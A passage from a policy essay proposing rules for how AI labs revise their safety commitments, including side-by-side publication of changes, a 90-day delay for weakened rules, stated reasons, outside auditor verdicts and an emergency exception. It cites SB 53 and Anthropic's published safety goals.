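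Labs should therefore be free to revise their commitments, but at present they can do so too quietly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that labs change their commitments unilaterally and that no forum exists in which they must justify their safety decisions. A few rules would let a lab learn from experience while making it obvious when the lab was simply giving up:

- The lab publishes the old and new texts side by side and marks each change as stronger, weaker or neutral.
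- Stronger rules take effect at once, and weaker ones only after 90 days.
- A weaker rule never applies to a model that the lab has already begun to test.
- The lab gives its reason for each weaker rule, and says whether it is new evidence, cost, competition or a request from a government.
- The outside auditor publishes its own view of whether the change makes the commitment weaker.

SB 53 already requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and promises to grade its own progress on them openly. It also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The waiting period and the auditor's verdict would be new, and they matter because a lab has a strong incentive to describe a weaker commitment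 as an improvement.

The waiting period needs an exception for emergencies, for instance if a lab discovers that people are learning something dangerous from its published tests. The lab could then suspend the rule immediately, tell the auditor why, and publish an explanation as soon as it was safe to do so. The duty to disclose government requests is harder to protect. An administration that wanted a safeguard gone could classify its request, and the lab would then have to publish the weaker rule but could not give the real reason.
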